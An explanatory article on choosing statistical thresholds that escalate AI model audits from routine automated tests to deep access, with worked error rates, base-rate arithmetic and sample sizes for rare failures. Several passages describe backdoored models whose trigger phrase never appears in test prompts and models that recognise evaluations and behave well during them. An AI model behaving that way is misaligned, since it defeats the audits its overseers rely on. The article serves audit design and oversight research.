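# Statistical triggers for escalating AI audits from routine tests to deep access

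## What an escalating audit is and how its trigger can go wrong

An escalating audit checks AI models in two tiers. Every model in the programme gets the same routine tests, in which software sends it a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers. Most models get only these tests. If a model's results cross a preset threshold, the auditors open a far more expensive investigation with deep access, meaning access to the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), its internal computations, its training records or the people who built it. The escalation trigger is the rule that determines from the test results whether to open this investigation.

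Test results depend partly on chance, so a trigger can escalate the audit of a sound model or fail to escalate the audit of a flawed one. Moving the threshold to make one of these errors rarer makes the other more common.

### Why two tiers

Audits with deep access cost too much to run on every model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give rough prices for audits of the companies with the most capable models, and stress that the figures are very uncertain. They estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit in which the auditors spend a few weeks to a few months, mostly querying the model. An audit with months of work, staff interviews and internal documents might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight with full access might cost several million a year.

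At $1 million each, audits of 1,000 models would cost $1 billion. This is a rough estimate, because these audits cover a company's practices as well as its models, and one audit could cover many versions of a model. Even limited audits would cost at least $300 million, so the routine tests in a large programme have to be less thorough than any audit Brundage and colleagues price, and almost entirely automated. Deep access also takes up evaluators' time. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months.

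Deep access also creates work and risks for the developer. Someone at the company has to set up the access and supervise it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its words can work out details of its architecture, and that one with full access to the internals may be able to recover weights. Leaked notes on how to get past a safeguard would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that on-site work, restricted accounts and non-disclosure agreements can probably contain these risks. That seems plausible for a handful of audits a year, but less so for hundreds.

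Routine tests avoid most of this. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, recommend query access as the minimum for any audit, partly because auditors can apply it widely without tailoring it to each model. But with query access alone, auditors see only the behaviour that their prompts happen to bring out. *AI Integrity* (2026) says such tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

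### What auditors can get access to

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three levels. Black-box access lets auditors send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer). Grey-box access gives them part of the internals. They might see log-probabilities (how likely the model rated each piece of text it produced) or fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access gives them everything, including the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and the gradients (how a change in each weight would change the result).

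The taxonomy has three dimensions: access to the model, information such as training data and internal test reports, and time. It combines these into access levels and matches the levels to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: queries, chain of thought, earlier versions, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model samples its words | White-box: adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning with the auditors' own training objective |
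| Information | Minimal: system prompt, topics in the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests | Substantial: adds detailed test methods and tool settings | Comprehensive: adds full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, or models that pose low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

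Practice falls short of this in places. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. METR, which measures what AI models can do, reports that for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it received query access to the final model and a version without safeguards, raw chains of thought, and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). This level of access is close to AL1. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post.

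Interviews with staff and decision records can reveal things that querying a model cannot, such as whether a company followed its own release rules. Brundage and colleagues include both from their second level of assurance upward. But records alone prove little about the product. Cen and Alur observe that neither good training data nor a sound training procedure rules out harmful behaviour.

In 2024, when audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, researchers argued against relying on queries alone. They said that access to the weights would let auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it, and that access to code, data and internal findings would let them design more targeted tests.

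An escalating audit is based on much of that argument, but the auditor must decide when the extra access is justified. Charnock and colleagues would choose the level of access mainly by how risky a model looks before testing. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. With a statistical trigger, the choice depends on the test results.

### The parts of a trigger

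Suppose auditors want to know whether a model tends to help with crimes when it should refuse. They send it 500 requests for such help and count the failures, meaning the answers that help. This count is the test statistic, the number on which they base their decision. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the model is clean, defined here as failing on at most 1% of such requests. If the count reaches the threshold, say 11 failures, the auditors take the action they have committed to, such as demanding the fine-tuning records and grey-box access.

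*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this a general form. A requirement is a function g, and a model f complies with it when g(f) ≤ 0. In the example g(f) is the model's true failure rate minus 0.01, so the two hypotheses are

H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 (clean)  and  H₁: g(f) > 0 (flawed).

The auditors never observe g(f). They observe 500 answers.

A model that fails exactly 1% of the time, the worst that still counts as clean, will average five failures in 500. Suppose the model under test fails 12 times. The p-value is the probability that the borderline clean model would do at least that badly by luck. If the prompts are independent, the binomial distribution gives

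P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(500, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.005, summing over k from 12 to 500.

About one clean model in 200 would fail this often. The probability that this model is clean also depends on how many of the screened models are flawed, so it is not necessarily 1 in 200.

The p-value describes one result, while the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity describe the trigger as a whole. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that the trigger escalates, and the sensitivity is the share of flawed models that it escalates. To calculate the sensitivity, the auditors have to assume a failure rate for flawed models. If flawed models fail on 3% of requests and every clean model is at the 1% limit, three possible thresholds compare as follows.

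| Escalate at | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more failures | 13.2% | 98.3% |
| 11 or more failures | 1.3% | 88.5% |
| 15 or more failures | 0.02% | 53.6% |

The usual procedure is to cap the false-alarm rate and then look for the most sensitive rule under that cap. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the cap the tolerance of the audit. Auditors need to set it before they see any results, because afterwards anyone with a stake in the outcome can find a reason to change the number of failures that triggers escalation by one or two.

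The choice of null hypothesis also determines who has to produce the evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* illustrates this with a New York City law on bias audits of automated hiring tools. If auditors presume that a tool complies, they must gather enough data to overturn that presumption, and the company has no incentive to hand data over. Presuming a violation instead puts the burden on the company. A trigger that presumes a system is compliant therefore favours a developer who keeps the test small. Cutting the test in the example from 500 prompts to 50, with a threshold of three failures to keep the false-alarm rate near 1.4%, lowers its sensitivity from 88.5% to 19%.

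All of these figures depend on assumptions about how the results are produced. If the 500 prompts are ten questions, each worded fifty ways, failures will cluster, and clean models will cross the threshold more often than the table shows.

The problem is worse when the flaw leaves no trace in the test. Suppose the flawed model has a backdoor that opens only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and none of the 500 prompts contains it. The model then fails 1% of the time, like a clean one, and the trigger's sensitivity is 1.3%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold to eight failures raises both to 13.2%. The trigger is no better than picking models at random, and no threshold will fix that. A flaw can also show up for users but not in the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's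 ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons why checks just before release are insufficient. To study how much deeper access helps with hidden flaws, researchers have planted flaws in models on purpose.

### Four outcomes and what they cost

When a clean model stays below the threshold, the audit ends after the routine tests. This result means only that the auditors did not find enough evidence to go further. It does not certify the model as sound, because a test of this kind can reject the null hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

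When a flawed model crosses the threshold, the programme pays for a deep investigation that may find the flaw or miss it.

A false alarm leads to the same investigation as a real one, but the investigation finds nothing. The developer may lose weeks before a release and has exposed its trade secrets for no benefit, and the auditors have spent time they needed for another model. If false alarms are frequent, people will probably stop taking alarms seriously, and that harm is harder to measure.

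When the trigger misses a flawed model, the model passes the audit and goes into use. Any harm comes later and depends on what the flaw does, ranging from a nuisance to a catastrophe. Misses are also the hardest error to count, because nobody investigates the models that passed.

An alarm is a reason to look further and should not count as a finding against the developer. Bad luck or a fault in the scoring software can produce one. Even when the bad behaviour is real, its cause may lie outside the model. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial adviser's AI assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator with black-box access can show that the harmful pattern exists, but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from the material fed into it. The firm that runs the assistant can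 use its logs to rule out some explanations. Only the model's developer, with the weights and the training data, can connect the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would have the regulator report a low-confidence finding about behaviour, and an alarm from routine tests deserves about the same weight. Deep access can also clear a model. Charnock and colleagues expect more access and time to reduce false positives as well as missed dangers.

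### An invented audit programme

The calculations below use a hypothetical programme that screens 1,000 models a year, including versions that companies have fine-tuned from someone else's model. Ten of the 1,000 have the flaw the auditors are looking for, a base rate of 1%. Every month, the auditors test each model on 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method.

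This programme is invented, and the ten flawed models are an assumption, since nobody knows what share of real models carries a given hidden flaw. But the monthly retests address a real problem, because models, the software around them and the ways people use them all change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

One round of testing produces 40,000 benchmark results, and twelve rounds produce 480,000 if every model stays in the programme all year. Nearly all of these results come from clean models, which outnumber flawed ones 990 to ten. At that ratio, even a 1.3% false-alarm rate would send more clean models than flawed ones to deep investigation.

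## Setting a threshold from error costs and base rates

In the 500-prompt test, clean models at the 1% limit average five failures and flawed models average 15. About three-quarters of clean models will have three to seven failures, and about three-quarters of flawed models will have 11 to 19. A model with nine failures could belong to either group.

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every possible threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. The thresholds of 15, 11 and eight failures compared earlier are three points, from left to right, on the curve for the 500-prompt test. Lowering the threshold from 15 failures to 11 adds 35 percentage points of sensitivity but only about one point to the false-alarm rate. Lowering it further to eight adds ten points of sensitivity and another 12 points to the false-alarm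 rate.

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the auditors escalate nothing, and ends in the top right, where they escalate everything. Picking models at random gives a point on the straight diagonal between these corners, as does testing for a backdoor with prompts that never contain its trigger phrase. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council measures a test's accuracy by the area under its curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The 500-prompt test would reach about 0.99, but only because its assumptions are so favourable. Changing the threshold only selects another point on the same curve, so raising the whole curve requires a better test.

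Auditors can also move a threshold unintentionally. The National Research Council worried that lie-detector examiners might keep the official cut-off but change the test conditions, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off. It describes a 1981 experiment in which six interpreters rated the charts of 30 people on an eight-point scale of confidence in their guilt. If all six had used the same cut-off on that scale, their false-positive rates would have ranged from 27% to 76%. The same problem can arise in an AI audit when graders must judge whether an answer "helps" with a crime. If they become stricter about borderline answers, a model can reach 11 failures with answers that would have passed when the auditors chose that threshold.

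### The most sensitive rule under a cap

Suppose the auditors cap the false-alarm rate at α. Many rules would satisfy the cap, and Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out which of them has the highest sensitivity. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result x is if the model is flawed than if it is clean:

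Λ(x) = P(x | flawed) / P(x | clean).

The best rule escalates when Λ(x) > k, with k chosen so that P(Λ(x) > k | clean) = α. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate finds more flawed models. (With whole-number counts there may be no k that gives exactly α, and the theorem then needs a coin toss for results right on the boundary.)

Each possible test result x that the auditors add to the escalation list raises the false alarm rate by P(x | clean) and the sensitivity by P(x | flawed). If the false alarm rate can be at most α, they should start with the results that add the most sensitivity per false alarm and continue down the list until they reach α.

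For x failures in 500 independent prompts, the ratio is

Λ(x) = 3ˣ · (0.97/0.99)⁵⁰⁰⁻ˣ.

Each additional failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 3.06, so more failures always mean stronger evidence, and a simple threshold on the count is the best rule. If flawed models failed mostly on certain prompts, such as requests about fraud, failures on those prompts would deserve extra weight, and a plain count would ignore some of the evidence.

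The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states the result for simple hypotheses, each of which fixes the probability of every outcome. Auditors can estimate these probabilities for clean models by testing many of them, but have to guess them for flawed models. A rule that is optimal against one kind of flaw may be poor against another.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

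The theorem does not specify α. One way to choose it is to assign a cost to each type of error. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, where C_M is the harm that a deep investigation would have prevented minus the cost of that investigation. If the investigation would find the flaw only half the time, C_M includes only half the harm.

Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the model is flawed. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_F, since the money is wasted only if the model is clean. Stopping has an expected cost of p·C_M. Escalating is cheaper when p·C_M > (1 − p)·C_F, which rearranges to

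p / (1 − p) > C_F / C_M.

The left side is the posterior odds of a flaw. By Bayes' rule, these equal the prior odds (flawed models to clean ones in the whole population) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a base rate π, the auditors should therefore escalate when

Λ(x) > (C_F / C_M) · (1 − π) / π.

This is the Neyman–Pearson rule again, but costs and the base rate now determine k. The National Research Council gives the same formula in an appendix, but by its own definitions, the printed version swaps the two costs.

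Take the model that failed 12 times. Its p-value was 0.005, which looks damning. The likelihood ratio is about 25. In the invented programme the prior odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are about 0.25 and the probability of a flaw is about 20%. Four out of five models with this result would be clean. (If most clean models fail on far fewer than 1% of requests, 12 failures would be stronger evidence than this.)

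Whether to escalate then depends on the costs. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 million, roughly the price Brundage and colleagues give for an audit that takes months of work. If a miss costs $2 million, the cost ratio is 0.5. The odds of 0.25 are below that ratio, so the auditors should stop. Stopping has an expected cost of $0.4 million, compared with $0.8 million for escalating. If a miss costs $20 million, the ratio falls to 0.05 and the auditors should escalate, because stopping now has an expected cost of $4 million. The decision changes when the cost of a miss is a little under $4 million.

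Applied to all 1,000 models, the same costs give these yearly totals:

| Escalate at | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs $2m | Total cost if a miss costs $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more failures | 30.8 | 0.7 | $32.1m | $44.2m |
| 11 or more | 13.1 | 1.1 | $15.4m | **$36.1m** |
| 12 or more | 5.2 | 1.8 | $8.8m | $41.3m |
| 13 or more | 1.9 | 2.6 | **$7.2m** | $54.6m |
| 14 or more | 0.6 | 3.6 | $7.8m | $72.7m |

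Weighting a miss ten times as heavily lowers the best threshold only from 13 failures to 11, but the lower threshold produces seven times as many false alarms.

### How many alarms are correct

The positive predictive value is the share of escalated models that are in fact flawed. If the trigger has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, a share πs of all models is flawed and escalated, and a share (1 − π)f is clean and escalated. Bayes' rule divides the first by the total:

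PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

A real test is unlikely to separate the groups as neatly as the 500-prompt example does. Suppose the programme's trigger has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It escalates nine of the ten flawed models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the same sensitivity, it would escalate nine flawed models and about one clean one, so about 90% of its alarms would be correct.

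The auditors cannot achieve this by raising the threshold, however. If the scores of clean and flawed models follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to cut false alarms from 5% to 0.1% also cuts sensitivity from 90% to about 43%. The auditors would find about four flawed models instead of nine, and would need a better test to cut false alarms that far and still find all nine.

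Nobody knows the true base rate, and the predictive value depends heavily on it:

| Flawed models per 1,000 | Correct alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 10 | 15% | 90% |
| 100 | 67% | 99% |

The number of alarms is weak evidence of which row applies. The 5% trigger produces about 51 alarms a year with one flawed model and about 59 with ten, and chance alone moves the yearly total by about seven in either direction. A hundred flawed models would produce about 135 alarms, which would stand out, but a trigger with a higher false-alarm rate than the auditors believed could also produce that many. The auditors would have to open the deep investigations to learn which was the cause.

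Expanding the programme can also lower the predictive value. If it covered 100,000 models, most of them harmless variants, and still only ten were flawed, even the 0.1% trigger would raise about 100 false alarms a year, and only 8% of its alarms would be correct. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) makes this point about the surveillance of people. In a city of a million innocent people, a false-alert rate of 0.0226% flags about 226 of them.

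### Spies and intruders

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge a positive result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The National Research Council's report illustrates this with a hypothetical lie-detector test that has an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, better than the committee thought real polygraphs could achieve. Two groups take the test: 10,000 government employees, of whom ten are spies, and 10,000 criminal suspects, of whom half are guilty. The report gives the counts, and the percentages are calculated from them.

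| Threshold set to catch | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failing employees who are spies | Share of failing suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of liars | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 83% |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 94% |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 98% |

The test is equally accurate in both groups. At the strictest threshold it classifies 9,953 of the 10,000 employees correctly, or 99.5%, while eight of the ten spies pass. (One chapter puts the number of correct results at 9,959, but that is the number of people who passed.)

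The report, published by the National Academies Press, also gives figures showing how much the base rate matters compared with the quality of the test. When one person in 1,000 is a spy and the threshold is set to catch half the spies, a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, little better than guessing, raises 545 false alarms for each spy caught. Improving the area to 0.90 reduces this to 70. If one person in 100 is a spy, the better test raises seven.

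The National Research Council concluded that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be grounds for action against an employee. An escalating audit treats an alarm the same way. The committee also observed that medicine can screen with imperfect tests because a more accurate test usually follows, but that polygraph screening had no such follow-up. An escalating audit relies on deep access as its follow-up, so deep access must actually distinguish flawed models from clean ones.

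The polygraph programmes had another problem that AI auditors could easily repeat. Among the first 2,000 people tested in the US Department of Energy's programme, 85 gave results that called for more testing. All 85 admitted minor security lapses, and examiners then cleared them. Some officials counted these cases as successes. The National Research Council objected that the programme's stated purpose was to find serious breaches, and that almost everyone with a clearance was said to have committed some minor lapse. A deep investigation of an AI model will probably also find something wrong, even if the model lacks the flaw the auditors were looking for. Nearly every escalation will therefore look justified unless the auditors define that flaw beforehand.

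Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a network produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so two records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if the software detects every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 means only two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it detects 70% of intrusions, 58% are correct. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% are correct even if every intrusion is detected, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

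Axelsson assumed both the intrusion rate and the staff's tolerance for false alarms, and had to base the second assumption on studies of power stations, ships and factories. The arithmetic is sound, and it gives a target to compare real systems with. Several published detectors had false-alarm rates ten to 1,000 times higher than the scenario allowed, although a few came close.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes this problem in practice. Stamp's detector for malicious computer commands averaged 99.4% accuracy in testing and caught all 83 attacks in a simulation, but it raised far more false alarms than expected on live data from many machines. Stamp attributes this to the low base rate of malicious commands. That is surely part of the explanation, though ordinary commands unlike those in the training data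 could also have contributed. Detectors of hidden intentions in language models have the same base rate problem when models with such intentions are rare.

### Adding a second test

Deep-access audits of all 59 flagged models would cost the hypothetical programme about $59 million, at $1 million each. The auditors could instead give the 59 models a second cheap test and open deep access only for those that fail it.

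Suppose the second test also has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first test's. On average, 8.1 of the nine flawed models and about 2.5 of the 50 or so clean ones will fail again. The predictive value rises from 15% to 77%, and the number of deep investigations falls to about 11. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.90/0.05 = 18, so one alarm raises them from 1/99 to about 0.18, and two raise them to about 3.3.

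Escalating only models that fail both tests lowers the overall sensitivity from 90% to 81%, because a flawed model now has two chances to pass. It also avoids about 47 false alarms, which would have cost $47 million, so the second test is worth having unless a miss costs more than about $52 million. If misses cost more than that, the auditors might instead escalate any model that fails either test. That would raise the sensitivity to 99%, but it would also double the false alarms to about 97, and only 9% of the alarms would be correct.

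These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, which auditors should not take for granted. Both tests might use the same scoring software, which misreads an unusual style of refusal as help. A model trained for legitimate security work might discuss attacks in ways that trigger both tests. If half of the clean models that fail the first test also fail the second, about 25 false alarms remain and the predictive value is only 25%. If all of them do, the second test adds nothing. The National Research Council makes the general point that dependence between tests reduces the amount of new information.

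Running more prompts of the same kind is therefore a poor second test, because it reduces sampling error but leaves systematic errors in place. A different scoring method, or a person reading the transcripts, is more likely to clear models that the first test wrongly flagged.

Shared misses are harder to fix. A flawed model that recognises the routine test and behaves well during it never reaches the second stage, so improving that stage won't catch it. This is a reason to keep the first threshold fairly low and use the second test to remove the false alarms.

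### Three ways to choose

Minimising the total number of errors does not give a useful threshold when flaws are rare. If 1% of models are flawed, a programme that escalated nothing would be right about 99% of them but miss every flawed one. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one group is rare, calls minimising total errors the classical approach. Auditors would do better to cap the false-alarm rate, minimise the expected cost, or fill a fixed number of places for deep investigation.

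Auditors can cap the false-alarm rate without knowing the base rate or putting a number on harm. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) recommends this kind of approach for problems such as disease screening, where some consequences, including anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify. A cap is also easy to defend to a developer, who can know in advance how likely a clean model is to be investigated. Nuclear inspectors also work to an agreed false-alarm rate.

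But auditors who cap the false-alarm rate still have to weigh misses against false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, escalating at 11 failures minimizes expected loss only if a miss is between 12 and 37 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, that ratio must be between about 120 and 370. Auditors who choose a 1.3% false-alarm rate because it looks respectable have accepted some such ratio without discussing it. When each model takes 40 benchmarks, auditors also have to decide what the cap applies to, and statisticians disagree about how lenient it may be.

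The cap on false alarms is also hard to guarantee. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) calls the choice of threshold the key step, because the threshold has to keep false alarms under the cap with high probability and still catch enough true cases. In practice, auditors would estimate the threshold from models they believe to be clean. If they set it at the highest score among n such models, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all n scored below the level that 5% of clean models exceed. The probability of this is at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59. For a cap of 0.1%, the same calculation requires 2,995 clean models, about three times as many as the programme screens in a year.

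Minimising expected cost is the best method when the inputs are known, because it adjusts the threshold to the stakes. A flaw that could help someone build a weapon would get a lower threshold than one that makes a model rude. The method is difficult to apply because the cost of a miss is hard to estimate. The National Research Council found it the hardest figure to estimate in its own analysis, since an undetected spy might do almost no damage or an enormous amount. It also recommended counting costs to all of society. This matters for AI audits too, because a false alarm mainly burdens the developer and the auditors, while a miss may harm the public.

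Rough estimates of the cost ratio and base rate can still help auditors choose a threshold. If each is uncertain by a factor of ten, the required likelihood ratio is uncertain by a factor of 100, but in the 500-prompt test that corresponds to a difference of only about four failures. The auditors could therefore narrow the choice to, say, nine to 13 failures, though false alarms would still range from 66 a year at nine to two at 13. The National Research Council suggests varying the assumptions over a reasonable range and looking for a choice that works reasonably well throughout, which here would probably be a threshold near the middle.

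Auditors can also set the threshold by how many deep investigations they can staff, a number they do know. If they can staff 20 a year, they rank the models by likelihood ratio and investigate the top 20. If the ranking is right, no other 20 models are expected to include more flawed ones. In the invented programme, this is close to escalating at 11 failures and would find almost nine of the ten flawed models.

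The number of places does not change with the number of flawed models. If 100 models were flawed, at least 80 would escape investigation because there are only 20 places. If only one were flawed, about 19 places would go to clean models. A developer's chance of an investigation would also depend on how everyone else's models scored that year, which is hard to justify if the investigation is expensive or delays a release.

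A fixed threshold chosen with the number of places in mind seems the most workable compromise for a programme that knows its budget but not its base rate. A threshold of eleven failures would escalate about 22 models, slightly more than the 20 places available. The auditors could then ask whether they consider a miss at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and raise the threshold if they do not. In a year when fewer than 20 models reach the threshold, they would leave the remaining places empty.

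## How many tests a rare failure takes to find

The 500-prompt test separates models that fail on 1% of requests from models that fail on 3%. Some failures are serious at far lower rates. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon once in 1,000 requests, it would help about 1,000 times in a million such requests. But it would average only half a failure in 500 prompts, so its audit would almost certainly end after the routine tests.

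A flawed model may show its flaw only rarely, which is a separate problem from the low base rate of flawed models. In this section, the invented programme still has ten flawed models among 1,000, but each fails on only one request in 1,000. Clean models never fail unless stated otherwise.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Let p be the probability that a model fails on any one prompt. If the prompts are independent, the probability that it answers all n of them safely is

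P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, a test of 500 prompts shows no failure 61% of the time. To catch the model 90% of the time, the auditors need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.1, which means

n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 2.3 / p,

or about 2,300 prompts. Testing all 1,000 models once would take 2.3 million prompts. If the failure occurred once in a million requests, each model would need 2.3 million prompts of its own.

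The same formula gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of a model that has passed. This limit is the value of p at which a clean run has a 5% chance, or (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 safe answers it is 0.6%, and after 2,300 it is 0.13%.

Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events do not show that a drug is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. In an AI audit, thoroughness depends on the prompts and on whatever grades the answers.

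### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change an auditor's opinion. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) Kaur compares an elevated-risk model, which fails at rate p, with an acceptable one, which fails at the lower rate rp. Most of the examples use r = 0.5. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

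Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With p = 0.001, a clean run on it has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower an auditor's probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 44%. The ratio gets closer to 1 as failures become rarer, because both models then pass nearly every time.

To multiply the odds of elevated risk by τ or less, where τ = 0.1 means a tenfold cut, the auditors need

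n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

The table gives the number of prompts needed for several goals. The 90% row comes from the formula for detecting a failure, and the other rows come from Kaur.

| Goal | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result halves the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 90% chance of at least one failure | 230 | 2,302 | 23,025 | 230,258 |
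| 95% chance of at least one failure | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Clean result cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

Kaur uses the term false certification for a model with a real failure rate of p passing all n tests without a failure, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001, this probability is 73.1% for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and 59.4% for AdvBench. If AdvBench were the programme's only test, about six in ten models with this failure rate would pass. At p = 0.01, the figure for AdvBench falls to 0.5%, so Kaur rejects the view that such benchmarks are worthless. Kaur assumed the failure rates, so these percentages reflect the size of the tests, not the behaviour of any actual model.

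Solving the sample-size formula for p gives a boundary. If N is the largest test anyone can afford, the rarest failure for which a clean result reaches the goal is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With N = 100,000 and r = 0.5, a clean run can halve the odds only if the elevated-risk model fails more than about once in 72,000 requests. Cutting the odds tenfold requires a rate above one in 22,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends that companies stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, since real failure rates are largely unmeasured.

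The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a large developer can exceed it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and counted misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. They set their limit for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. Even with this much data, they predicted that one behaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 answers when it actually occurred 35.2 times, mainly because the simulation did not match the real product closely enough.

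Kaur derives τ from the costs of the two errors, as the expected-cost escalation rule does. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01, which takes 9,204 clean prompts at p = 0.1%. This number depends heavily on the starting odds. If only ten models in 1,000 are flawed, the same regulator is almost indifferent before any testing, and even a short clean run would justify release.

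### One failure against a clean sheet

For exactly one failure in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) · [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹.

On AdvBench with p = 0.001, one failure multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54, while a clean sheet divides them by 1.3. The failure is the stronger evidence. The two are equally strong at

p× ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

which for 520 prompts is 0.13%, or about one request in 750. Below that rate a single failure outweighs a clean sheet, and above it the clean sheet is stronger. In a test of 100,000 prompts the crossing point falls to about one in 144,000.

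Kaur's example of the second case is a failure rate of 1%, where finding no failures in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one failure. A single failure is also evidence for the acceptable model, because that model would average 2.6 failures and the elevated-risk model 5.2.

These results depend heavily on r. With r = 0.5, one failure can at most double the odds that a model is unacceptable, however rare failures are, because acceptable models fail too. If acceptable models never fail, one genuine failure is enough to show that the model is unacceptable.

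### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. Kaur argues that this rate is not very informative unless one also knows how often the attack works on acceptable models. Suppose a selective attack works on 90% of flawed models and 10% of acceptable ones, while an indiscriminate attack works on 90% and 85%. If the invented programme escalated every model that an attack broke, either attack would find nine of the ten flawed models. Among the 990 acceptable models, the selective attack would raise 99 false alarms and the indiscriminate one about 840.

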